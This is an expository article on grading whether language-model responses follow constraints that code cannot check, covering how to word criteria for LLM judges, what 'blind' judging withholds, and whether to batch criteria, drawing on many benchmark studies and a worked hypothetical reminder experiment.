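# Grading instruction compliance with language-model judges when code cannot check it: single criteria, blinding and second judges

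## Constraints that code cannot check, and the models that judge them

Instruction following is the degree to which a language model does what its instructions require. An instruction usually combines a task with requirements on the result, called constraints. For example, "Summarise this report in under 100 words, in a formal tone" sets one task and two constraints. To measure instruction following, researchers collect responses and decide whether each one complies, one constraint at a time. A short program can check some constraints, such as the word limit. For the many that no program can check, such as the formal tone, researchers now commonly have a second language model read the response and answer pass or fail.

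The second model makes mistakes that can hide the difference a study is trying to measure, or change its size. How far a result can be trusted therefore depends on how the researchers questioned the model and how they checked its answers.

### What a program can check

The usual starting point is IFEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) from researchers at Google and Yale. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that human graders were slow and expensive, and that a language model used as a grader might be biased or not good enough. They therefore used only "verifiable instructions", which a simple program can check. They chose 25 types, including a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a ban on commas and output in a given data format, and wrote 541 prompts that each contain one or more of them.

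A program of this kind, called a code checker, takes the response and returns true or false. For "under 100 words", it splits the text at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the count with 100. The same response always gets the same answer, and anyone who doubts it can read the rule.

Code checkers still make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence in bold, it adds asterisks to the text, and a plain string comparison fails a response that any reader would pass. They therefore added a second, looser score. The program tries every combination of stripping the formatting marks, dropping the first line and dropping the last line, and passes the response if any version complies. GPT-4's share of instructions followed rose from 83.57% to 85.37% under the looser score. But a response that exceeds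 a word limit may also pass once its first line is gone, so they report both scores.

The constraint "offer no advice the user did not ask for" is hard to check with code. A checker that searched for "you should" or "I recommend" would fail a response that tells a customer "you should receive the parcel on Tuesday", which is a forecast, and pass one that ends "many people find it helps to ring the courier", which is advice. A longer list of phrases would not be enough, because the checker must also determine whether the user wanted the advice, and that depends on what the user wrote. Zhou and colleagues were referring to the same difficulty when they called the standard behind "write with a funny tone" unclear, and IFEval has no constraints of that sort.

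### From programs to judges

Leaving out constraints that code cannot check made IFEval's grading more certain but narrowed its coverage, and a later comparison gives an idea of how much. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, built a benchmark called RealInstruct from requests that people had actually typed to AI assistants. They used GPT-4 to split each request into a task, any context the task needs, and a list of constraints (conditions, limitations or requirements that shape the output). Each constraint had to stand on its own, so that a grader could check it without reading the others. They then inspected the test set, which has 302 requests containing 1,055 constraints. Only 6.3% of RealInstruct's constraints matched any of IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of those types never occurred.

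Code can still check some of the other 93.7%. One user wanted a Twitter post with no hashtags, in "a funny and mean tone". A program can look for the hash sign, though IFEval has no hashtag rule, but judging the tone takes a reader. Because the requests were so varied, Ferraz and colleagues considered it infeasible to write rules for them and had a language model judge every constraint, one at a time. They describe this as giving up some of the repeatability of programs, which check requests that few people make, in order to evaluate requests that people do make.

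According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval, has a checking function for each of its 58 types of constraint, whereas FollowBench uses a strong language model where code does not apply. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both code and a language model to check a single list of 21 constraints. Programs check the 13 that concern formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure, such as a limit of 25 words per sentence. A language model grades the other eight, which concern meaning or business and legal accuracy, such as "avoid contradictions".

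*TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls constraints "hard" if a deterministic program can verify them and "soft" if checking them requires an understanding of meaning. In the training set it used, 77.7% of constraints were soft. Code should still check the hard ones, because on those the paper's rule checker reached 96.0% precision against human experts' labels, compared with 86.0% for the best of the four language models tested.

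Code may be able to grade little in tests of everyday work. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, models that work through files and applications on a user's behalf, on 100 everyday tasks. A language model grades 90 of them and code grades the other ten, because most such requests call for a note, a reply or an edited file, which string matching grades poorly. The model judges 721 separate pass-or-fail statements across the 90 tasks, and the researchers compared a sample of its verdicts with those of human annotators. In one task, the separate checks showed why agents failed, which a single overall grade would not have done. Asked to choose a restaurant from conflicting records, agents picked the right venue in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed all nine checks. Another 518 failed only because the answer did not name the files that supported it.

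### A reminder, 800 responses and a judge

In a hypothetical experiment, a team runs an assistant whose system prompt, the standing text a developer places before every conversation, contains the constraint "offer no advice the user did not ask for". The assistant often breaks it. For example, a user asks what a dishwasher error code means, and the assistant explains the code but then adds that the machine would benefit from descaling twice a year. The team wants to know whether a reminder, a sentence at the end of the system prompt that repeats the constraint, would raise compliance. It collects 400 responses without the reminder and 400 with it. Each condition is called an arm of the experiment.

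Suppose that 60% of the responses without the reminder truly comply (240 of 400), and 70% of those with it (280 of 400). The effect size is the difference in compliance between the two arms, here 10 percentage points. The team does not know these rates and can only estimate them by having a person or a model grade the 800 responses.

In *HUSH-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave assistants a record of earlier conversations that contained one sensitive disclosure, then asked harmless questions and measured how much each response drew on the old material unasked. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score rose from 0.3 without the record to 70.9 with all of it, on a scale where 100 is worst. In a further condition, they added one sentence asking for restraint to the prompt, and they report that the models responded strongly to it.

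The team grades its 800 responses with a judge, a language model that decides whether a response meets a constraint. The criterion is the wording of the constraint given to the judge. A verdict is the judge's answer on one response and one criterion. For example, in *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice problems that nobody has pointed out to them, the judge receives only the output and one criterion and returns pass or fail.

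A verdict can go wrong in two directions. The table sets them out, with the true counts from the experiment in the left-hand column.

| | Judge passes the response | Judge fails the response |
|---|---|---|
| Truly compliant (240 without the reminder, 280 with it) | correct pass | wrong fail |
| Truly non-compliant (160 without the reminder, 120 with it) | wrong pass | correct fail |

Sensitivity is the share of truly compliant responses that the judge passes (correct passes divided by the top row's total). Specificity is the share of truly non-compliant responses that the judge fails (correct fails divided by the bottom row's total). A judge that made no errors would score 100% on both and report the true 60% and 70%.

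A judge can easily have high sensitivity without high specificity, or the reverse. One that passed everything would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Both arms would show full compliance, and the team would conclude that the reminder did nothing. Ferraz and colleagues included this baseline when they compared judges on a set of labelled responses. The responses met 81.4% of the constraints, so the baseline was right 81.4% of the time even though it caught no failures.

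High compliance figures deserve some suspicion for the same reason. All seven models that Purpura and colleagues tested, even the small ones, complied with "avoid contradictions" more than 99% of the time. Purpura and colleagues take this as a sign that models handle high-level coherence well, which may be right, but a judge with low specificity would have produced the same figures. Their judge scored responses from 1 to 10, and they converted the scores to pass or fail at the halfway mark. It did not pass everything, since it failed between 21% and 34% of responses on a constraint against unsupported superlatives. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.82 and 0.83, but these figures combine both kinds of error and so don't show which kind the judge makes.

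Sensitivity and specificity can have the opposite meanings in other papers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) treat a defect as the thing the judge has to detect, so their specificity is the share of error-free text that the judge does not flag. This corresponds to sensitivity as defined above.

### Three meanings of "blind"

Authors often describe their judge as blind, but they do not all mean the same thing. The judge may lack any of three kinds of information.

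Some studies hide from the judge which experimental arm a response came from. *The Severance Problem* (2026) withheld the prompting condition but showed the judge the response, the user's profile, the scenario and a list of claims. *HandsOnAid* (2026), an evaluation of an offline first-aid assistant, replaced the names of the tested configurations with hashes (meaningless strings of characters) but still gave the judge the question, a reference answer and the scoring rubric. Removing labels may not be enough, because a judge is arm-blind only if nothing in its input reveals the arm. Xu and colleagues withheld the names of the model and the memory condition from their judge, but they concede that "content can still reveal condition".

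The judge may also not see the surrounding conversation. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had a model answer a question, showed it the views of six supposed peers, and had it answer again. Their "blind" judge read the question and the final answer but not the peers' views. They compare this with clinical trials, where the clinicians who assess patients often do not know who received which treatment. The comparison fits their design because the peers' views were the treatment, so hiding that part of the conversation also hid the treatment. In other experiments, hiding the conversation may be neither necessary nor sufficient to hide the experimental condition. A judge can read a whole conversation without learning which condition it came from, while a careless file name can reveal the condition to a judge that sees only the response. A judge is called context-free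 if it sees the response and the criterion but neither the conversation nor the system prompt.

In the remaining case, the judge does not know the requirement. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval prompts by having the judge read each response without the instruction behind it. The model that had written the response then revised it using the judge's feedback, and a code checker scored the result. The share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%, but it rose to 87% when the model was told to revise and given no other feedback. A judge that does not know the constraint cannot grade compliance with it, even if the researchers carefully hide which arm each response came from.

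Readers learn little from a report of "blind" judging unless it specifies what was withheld from the judge. The team with the reminder wants to give the judge the constraint but withhold which arm each response came from. It is harder to decide how much of the conversation to show, because without the user's message the judge cannot tell whether the user asked for advice.

### The order of the work

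The steps of such a study depend on one another, so their order is largely fixed. The team first confirms that the constraint needs a judge and writes it as a criterion. It then decides how many criteria go into one call to the judge and which texts accompany the response, and it removes anything that would reveal which arm the response came from. Once the wording and input are final, the team compares the judge's verdicts with human labels, which are people's verdicts on the same responses and criterion. Changing the wording or input after this comparison would produce a judge whose sensitivity and specificity nobody has measured. Next, a different model grades the same responses on the same criterion as a second judge. The team interprets the effect size last, and it may differ between the two judges.

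## Deciding what needs a judge and writing each constraint as a criterion

A system prompt usually contains several constraints, and the team should sort them before writing anything for a judge. A program should check any constraint that code can decide. Some constraints need both a program and a judge, because code can check one part but another requires understanding the text. Suppose the assistant in the reminder experiment must also keep its replies under 120 words and give the order number whenever a user asks about an order.

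| Constraint | What code checks | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reply under 120 words | the word count | nothing |
| Give the order number when the user asks about an order | whether the reply contains the number on record | whether the user asked about an order |
| Offer no advice the user did not ask for | whether there is a complete reply to grade | whether the reply contains unrequested advice |

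### What to leave to code

Sending all three constraints to the judge would be less work, but the verdicts might look more dependable than they are. Shergadwala (2026) measured how misleading that appearance can be in *The Stability Trap*. Four models wrote 320 texts for two personnel applications, one for drafting performance reviews and one for drafting career statements. The same four models then judged every text against yes-or-no questions, giving a verdict and a short justification each time. Each judge graded each text 90 times at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

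Verdicts from repeated runs agreed more than 99% of the time, on word limits as well as on tone, but the justifications varied far more. Shergadwala extracted the evidence from each justification (a number, a quotation or an assertion), grouped equivalent evidence, and used the share of runs in the largest group to measure how stable the reasoning was. That share was above 96% for questions about whether a particular phrase appeared, but 19% for the question of whether a performance review had at most 200 words. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the review both times.

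Low stability matters less for judgments of style. When judges assessed whether a career statement felt action-oriented, the share was 35%, partly because they cited "transform" in one run and "lead" in another. Both words may be good evidence, whereas two different word counts for the same text cannot both be right. Shergadwala did not compare the verdicts with correct answers, so we don't know how many were wrong, but the study does show that a consistent verdict can rest on an invented number. Shergadwala recommends using code to check everything it can verify, such as word limits, data formats and exact phrases, and keeping judges for tone, reading comprehension and complex grammar.

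*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) did have correct answers to compare a judge's verdicts against, for an even simpler requirement, that Python code must parse. Code has to parse, meaning that it follows the language's grammar, before it can run, and a standard parser can check this immediately. Fetanat had three versions of a small model attempt 421 programming problems 128 times each, and a larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B, judged the answers without running them. Two of the versions had received extra training, and 63% and 67% of their answers did not parse, mostly because of a stray closing bracket. For the worse of these two, the judge approved 83% of the answers that parsed and 61% of those that did not, so its specificity on unparseable code was about 39%.

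The headline score hid nearly all of this damage. It counted a problem as solved if the judge approved at least one of 128 attempts, which gave the damaged model 96.4% and the undamaged one 97.2%. When Fetanat also required an approved answer to parse, the damaged model's score fell to 66.5% and the undamaged model's did not change. The generous scoring rule explains part of the masking, because the judge's scores for the two models differed by 16 points when each model had only one attempt per problem. Fetanat describes a single incident whose cause is unknown, and recommends reporting the share of answers that parse beside any judge's score. Requiring a response to pass both a program and the judge suits any constraint that code can partly check.

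Code can also settle whether a criterion applies. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in simulated customer phone calls. A program checks which actions the model took and with what details, while a judge handles questions such as whether the caller had consented. Some criteria apply only to some calls. For example, a model cannot recover a misheard word if all the caller's words came through intact. Where the scenario data or the program's results determine whether a criterion applies, code decides and the judge must agree. The judge decides only conditions that require reading the conversation, such as whether the caller changed her mind. Criteria that do not apply do not count toward the score.

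Code also checks the judge's evidence. A judge that marks a rule as broken must quote the rule word for word from the model's instructions, and a program confirms that the quotation appears there. Mishra and colleagues point out that this catches invented quotations but not misreadings. They planted one defect in each of nine calls, and the grade each defect targeted changed every time, but they have not yet compared their judges with blinded human raters.

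### One requirement, with its limits written down

A constraint in a system prompt is a command to the assistant, but a judge needs a statement that is true or false of the response. Published guidelines for writing such statements largely agree, and they start with the rule that each criterion should contain one requirement. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) says a criterion should hold exactly one thing that can fail independently. *GIM* (2026) gives as a bad example a criterion that a response names Ares as the god of war and also says that he is the son of Zeus and Hera. If the response gets only the name right, the judge has to guess how to grade it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) advises splitting most criteria that contain the word "and". Compound criteria also made the smallest judge in Shergadwala's study less consistent. Its repeated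 verdicts usually agreed more than 98% of the time, but only 88.6% of the time on a question that combined checks on a text's first sentence. Splitting produces more criteria, and whether to grade them in the same call to the judge is a separate decision.

The criterion should also make sense to someone who has read nothing else about the study. In *GIM*, "calculates the length of side AB" is a bad criterion because the judge would have to work out the length, and adding "as 12 meters" fixes it. If a criterion about conduct is incomplete, it usually lacks a definition. *RubricArmor* (2026) requires a clear boundary for passing and warns against obligations that the task does not support. Judges sometimes add such obligations themselves. In one case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer for not calling the required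 filter a necessary safeguard, although the answer described the filter. Judges can also make errors when the wording is clear. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output under a criterion that required Chinese, reasoning that the user had written in English.

Borderline cases need a rule before grading starts. The judge's prompt in *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) requires a "no" when a constraint is only partly satisfied, or when the judge is uncertain or would have to infer compliance. Judges are bad at using a third answer, "partial". In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 constraints as "yes", "partial" or "no" and compared the labels with those of several judges. The judges were good at recognising "yes", worse at "no" and worst by far at "partial", which they tended to upgrade to "yes". Because a strict rule counts doubtful cases as failures, it tends to raise specificity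 but lower sensitivity.

"Not applicable" also needs a definition, or it should not be an option. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), the judge may answer "n/a" only if the response is on a topic where the constraint does not apply. Without such a limit, a judge may use the answer to mean that it found nothing to object to. If it did so for 40 of the 280 compliant responses in the arm with the reminder, and made no other mistakes, measured compliance in that arm would be 240 out of 360, or 66.7%, and the measured effect would shrink from 10 points to 6.7.

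Conditional constraints are especially prone to this problem. Shergadwala left them out of the study because a judge that sees only the output cannot tell whether a missing action was a failure or its condition never arose. The constraint on unrequested advice is also conditional, which is another reason to show its judge the user's message.

The team's first draft turns the command into a statement:

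> **Draft 1.** The response contains no advice that the user did not ask for.

This contains one requirement and leaves out accuracy and politeness, which the constraint does not mention. But two careful readers could still disagree about "many people find it helps to ring the courier". The second draft defines the terms:

> **Draft 2.** The response contains no advice that the user did not ask for. Advice is any recommendation to do, buy or avoid something, even if it is phrased as a fact or as what other people do. The user asked for advice if they requested a recommendation or help with a problem in the message, but only on the subject of that request.

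The courier sentence now fails unless the user wanted help with a delivery, and "you should receive the parcel on Tuesday" passes because it isn't a recommendation. Draft 2 doesn't specify how to grade safety warnings or the steps of a procedure the user asked about. Its first sentence also contains two negatives.

### Things a response must not do

*FireBench* (2026) tests required content and prohibited content as separate categories, and the wording of criteria should separate them too. To pass a response under a prohibition, the judge must confirm that something is absent. If the criterion is worded as a negation, the judge must also keep track of whether "yes" means pass or fail.

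Judges sometimes misapply negated rules. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared affirmative and negated versions of the same rules for grading Korean customer-support dialogues. Negation reduced agreement far more when the rules were in Korean than when they were in English, so the problem is smaller for a team working in English. In one case the judge correctly identified the relevant behaviour in its rationale but then applied the negated rule backwards. Someone checking only the rationales would have missed the error. The paper recommends stating requirements affirmatively where possible.

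A prohibition has no natural affirmative form, but the team can ask about the forbidden thing and reverse the answer afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, did this when they tested whether assistants give reminders at the right moment. In some of their conversations the right behaviour was to give no reminder. They asked the judge whether the response contained the reminder and scored "yes" as a failure, so that the judge never had to verify an absence. The third draft follows their example:

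> **Draft 3.** Does the response recommend that the user do, buy or avoid something on a subject the user did not ask for advice about? Count recommendations phrased as facts or as other people's habits, and count safety warnings. Do not count forecasts, or steps in a procedure the user asked about. If you find such a recommendation, or are unsure whether a sentence qualifies, quote it and answer "present". Otherwise answer "absent".

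A program then converts "present" to a fail and "absent" to a pass, and checks that the quoted sentence appears in the response. The criterion has no "not applicable" option because a reply without unrequested advice complies whatever the user wanted. Safety warnings count as unrequested advice because the system prompt makes no exception for them. If the team disagrees with this rule, it should change the system prompt before collecting any responses.

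The choice of labels also matters. *LexRubric* (2026) uses "met" for both good and bad features, and takes several paragraphs to explain to its judge that "met" on a negative criterion means the fault is there. Labelling each feature "present" or "absent" makes that explanation unnecessary.

### Required content that is missing

A judge can quote the sentence that breaks a prohibition, but it has no sentence to quote when a response leaves out something required. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much difference this makes, using notes of medical consultations. They corrected a set of reference notes against the consultation transcripts, then built 500 pairs, each with a corrected note and a copy with a single error. They made the error by removing a fact in 298 pairs and by adding or altering one in the other 202.

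They tried eight simple judge designs that read the transcript and the whole note and returned one overall verdict or score. When the flawed note had added or altered facts, the judges rated it below the clean version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When it had missing facts, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is guessing. In practice, a judge sees one note and has no clean version to compare it with. Under that condition, the best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones. Telling the judge to look for omissions, changing the answer format, taking eight votes and having a program optimise the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector.

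Fox and colleagues improved the detection of omissions by replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a list of specific ones. In their pipeline, one call, without access to the note, lists the facts that the transcript establishes. Another grades how important each fact is, and a third stage checks whether the note contains each fact. The pipeline flags a note if any critical fact is absent. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. When the judge had room to reason at length, a single prompt that told it to make the list and then check each item caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

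Giving a judge the pipeline's list but still asking for one overall score raised the share of pairs it ordered correctly from 57% to only 63%. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging any absent critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as averaging the verdicts into a score, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. Neither method could handle a fact that the note repeated under another heading. On real notes that commercial software had drafted, false alarms rose to 22% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt.

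These percentages come from clinical notes and mostly from one family of judge models. A second family caught more omissions in single notes but was still much better at spotting added or altered facts, so the pattern probably carries over to other kinds of text. Its effect on a constraint depends on the wording. "State the return deadline" is already a specific check. "Include everything the customer needs to return the item" has the weakness that Fox and colleagues found, and the team should replace it with a separate criterion for each required item (the deadline, the address, the label).

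Unrequested advice is added content, which judges find more easily, but that doesn't guarantee high specificity. On a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, the best of the eight designs found only 51% of the wrong statements at a 10% false-alarm rate. Spotting those errors took medical knowledge, which spotting a descaling tip does not, so the team's judge may do better, but the team will have to measure it to know.

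### Signs of a bad criterion

The team can find many faults in a criterion before collecting more than a few human labels. It should use spare responses for this, not the 800 in the experiment, to avoid fitting the wording to the data it will later grade.

If a judge gives different verdicts for two wordings of a criterion that mean the same thing, one verdict is wrong, so the team can detect a problem without knowing the correct answer. Some verdicts change even when the wording stays the same, so the team also needs a baseline. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared each judge's agreement across rewordings with its agreement with itself on repeated runs. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks across 25 judges, and by far the most on the task with an ordered scale, which is a reason to prefer pass or fail. Suppose the team grades 100 spare responses and finds that 3 verdicts change when it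 repeats Draft 3 and 12 change when it uses a paraphrase. The extra 9 suggest a problem with the wording, and the sentences behind them will probably show which phrase is at fault. Layout also affects verdicts. Lee and colleagues changed 3% to 11% of verdicts, depending on the judge, just by reordering or reformatting the prompt.

Verdicts can also be too stable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical conversations without changing the responses, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% did for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor reversals despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. A team can easily run the same test. If the judge gives the same answer when asked whether a response contains unrequested advice and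 whether it is free of unrequested advice, the judge is probably reacting to the response's general quality.

Frequent "not applicable" answers suggest that the team hasn't defined when the criterion applies, or is using it on conversations where it can't apply. In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge marked 16 of 100 items "not applicable". Nine items had that reference label, and only six were in both groups. Raw agreement on whether the criterion applied was still 87%, because it plainly applied to most items, but Cohen's kappa was 0.41.

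Finally, people should be able to apply the criterion. *PRBench* (2025) calls a criterion objective if most readers would agree on whether a response satisfies it. Two members of the team can grade the same 20 spare responses separately and discuss every difference. One may have counted "let me know if you would like some maintenance tips" as advice and the other as an offer, which Draft 3 does not cover. Writing such decisions down probably helps models too. When Fox and colleagues had pairs of models grade the importance of clinical facts, kappa was 0.18 without written definitions and 0.66 with them, though the second figure came from a different pair and a larger set of facts. If two colleagues still disagree after discussing a case, the constraint is unclear, and there is no correct verdict for a judge to reach on that case.

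## Grading one criterion per call or several at once

Suppose six of the constraints in the assistant's system prompt need a judge, including the one on unrequested advice and others on matters such as tone and whether the reply answers the question. The team can give each criterion its own call to the judge (single-criterion grading) or put all six into one call and get six verdicts back (batched grading).

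### The two procedures

In single-criterion grading, a program works through every pair of response and criterion. It fills a template with one user message, one reply and one criterion, and sends it as a new conversation, so that nothing carries over from earlier calls. It then reads the answer and stores it under the identifiers of that response and that criterion. A template for the advice criterion could be this short:

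> Below are a user's message and an assistant's reply. Answer one question about the reply and ignore everything else about it.
> User's message: (text)
> Reply: (text)
> Question: (Draft 3)
> Quote the sentence that decides the answer, if there is one. Then write "present" or "absent" on the last line.

In batched grading, the program makes one call for each response and splits the answer into separate verdicts afterwards:

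> Below are a user's message, an assistant's reply and six questions labelled Q1 to Q6. Answer each question on its own, without using your answer to one as evidence for another.
> User's message: (text)
> Reply: (text)
> Questions: (Q1 to Q6, each with its permitted answers)
> Return one entry per question, with its label, a quotation if there is one, and the answer. Use every label exactly once.

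The labels guard against a judge that skips a question or answers out of order. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, which introduces the judge benchmark RuVerBench, uses them in its batched prompts and tells the judge not to rely on position. The team's program should reject any reply with a missing or repeated label.

### The case for each

The main argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which a rater's verdict on one quality influences the verdict on the next. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite studies of it in human raters from as early as 1920. In an experiment, a halo can distort the effect size as well as individual verdicts. Suppose the reminder also makes some replies curt. Of the 280 compliant replies in that arm, 40 fail the criterion on tone, and in half of those the failure leads the judge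 to report unrequested advice that isn't there. If the judge makes no other mistakes, measured compliance with the advice constraint drops from 70% to 65% in that arm, and the measured effect shrinks from 10 points to 5.

*Autorubric*, a grading framework by the same two researchers, makes a separate call for each criterion by default. This is meant to reduce halo effects and to keep the judge from answering a question about one criterion with evidence about another.

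Separate calls also make errors easier to trace. The team can check a wrong verdict against one question and one explanation, then reword that criterion without affecting the other five. In a batch, rewording one criterion changes the input for all six, so the team would have to test all six again. A broken reply also loses fewer verdicts when each call grades one criterion. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran a DeepSeek model both ways, nine failed single-criterion calls lost nine verdicts, while five failed batched calls lost 24.

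Batching criteria takes fewer calls and sends the response text only once. It also lets the judge read the criteria together. If one criterion asks for a full explanation of the error code and another forbids unrequested advice, a judge that sees both can better tell which one covers "switch the machine off at the wall first". With separate calls, the wording of each criterion has to define that boundary, as Draft 3 does for the steps of a procedure. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had their judges assess all of a response's constraints in one pass. Citing their own earlier work, they describe this as cheaper and as better for models that reason before they answer.

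### What batching does to accuracy

The most worrying evidence against batching comes from RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human-labeled pairs of a model output and a criterion. About two thirds of the pairs concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The rest concern coding trajectories, the full records of an AI agent's work on a programming task, which average 49,400 tokens. Judges are scored on balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50. The researchers tested six judges on a fixed fifth of the benchmark, comparing one criterion per call with up to five.

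On research reports, the changes in accuracy were small and included both gains and losses. With four criteria per call, they ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.8. On coding trajectories, every judge lost accuracy when a call held four or five criteria. With five, Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4. GLM-5.1 had scored 80.8 on the full set of coding items with one criterion per call, so a loss of that size would leave it close to guessing. Even with two criteria per call, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points, though Seed 2.0 Pro lost only 1.9.

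The researchers attribute the loss to the judge having to make several decisions over the same long record, with the evidence for each scattered among tool calls, edits and repairs. Part of the loss may instead come from unreadable replies. When a program could not read a judge's reply, the researchers assigned random verdicts, so one unreadable batched reply would randomise several verdicts at once. The exact size of the losses is also uncertain, because a fifth of the coding items contains only about 29 failures if failures are as common there as in the whole set. Still, repeated runs of the same judge typically differed by about a point or less, so variation between runs doesn't explain losses of 20 or 30 points.

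Rao and Callison-Burch tested batching on much shorter texts. Their paper is mainly about replacing language-model judges with cheap classifier models, which often works, though both kinds tend to make the same errors. In an appendix, they had three language models grade 5,003 pairs of response and criterion from nine test sets, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all of a response's criteria in one call. The table gives the change in accuracy from separate to batched calls, in percentage points.

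| Test set | Criteria per item | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry exam answers (RiceChem) | 6.8 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Chatbot replies on health (HealthBench) | 2.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Language learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 6 | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| Dialogue turns (FED-Turn) | 8 | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 10 | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
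| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 4 | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 3 | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| Dialogue replies (USR-TC) | 5 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Dialogue replies (USR-PC) | 5 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| All nine | 4.9 | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| All except the essays | | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |

The difference is small and slightly favours batching overall. Only Luna's and Gemini's gains on the essays remain significant after the paper's main correction for making 27 comparisons. Those gains may come more from milder marking than from better reading, because both judges marked the essays well below the human raters and batching made them less harsh. Luna's average mark was 1.28 levels too low with separate calls and 1.05 with batched ones. Batching raised Luna's accuracy on syntax from 13% to 31% but lowered it on cohesion from 45% to 33%. The chemistry and health sets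 are the closest to compliance grading because their criteria are pass-or-fail, and no change there exceeds 2.2 points.

Although accuracy was similar, batching the calls changed Luna's verdict on 24.3% of pairs, Gemini's on 11.6% and DeepSeek's on 22.6%. Some of that is ordinary instability, because repeating identical batched calls on a tenth of the items changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts, respectively. On those items, switching procedure changed between 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points more verdicts than a repeat did. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, which may account for a little of this difference. The team should therefore choose one procedure before it tests the judge against human labels, and use it for both arms.

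The two studies most likely disagree because the texts they graded differ in length. A judge can answer seven questions about a chemistry answer of about 120 words much more easily than it can search a 49,000-token record for seven kinds of evidence. The team's assistant writes replies of under 120 words, so batching would probably reduce accuracy only a little. Someone grading long agent records should use separate calls. For lengths in between, a team can run a small pilot in which the judge grades 100 spare responses both ways and a person labels the ones on which the verdicts differ.

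### How well judges grade individual constraints

With one criterion per call, the best judges on RuVerBench were about as accurate as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7 on research reports, compared with 94.5 for the human annotators, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 on coding trajectories, compared with 90.5. The researchers scored the annotators against the final agreed labels. Weaker judges fell far behind on the coding trajectories, where Qwen3.5-27B scored 74.0.

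The weaker judges were also more sensitive to the prompt. An instruction to pass only explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt that helps one judge may harm another. On research reports, neither this instruction nor one to accept equivalent wording changed any judge's score by more than 4 points.

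Two benchmarks test judges on the constraints of ordinary instructions. Both put the whole list of constraints in one call, so their results describe batched grading. In one of them, MCJudgeBench, Lee and colleagues labelled 555 constraints "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial", so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. They tested seven models, four of them both with and without reasoning, and only three of the eleven configurations beat that figure. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%.

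Accuracy is the wrong measure when labels are this unbalanced. Lee and colleagues also report macro-F1. A judge gets a high F1 score for a label only if it finds most of the cases with that label and is usually right when it assigns it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, with each label counted equally however rare it is. A judge that always answered "yes" would score about 0.31. The judges tested scored between 0.44 and 0.64, so they detect failures, though not well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the highest macro-F1 (0.637) but an accuracy of only 82.8%.

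Choosing a judge by its consistency alone can mean choosing a less accurate one. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times with some randomness in its output and counted the constraints on which its label changed between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its label on 2.9% of constraints, the lowest share of any judge, but its macro-F1 was a middling 0.585. With reasoning, its macro-F1 rose to 0.603 and its accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.8%, but its label changed on 14.1% of constraints.

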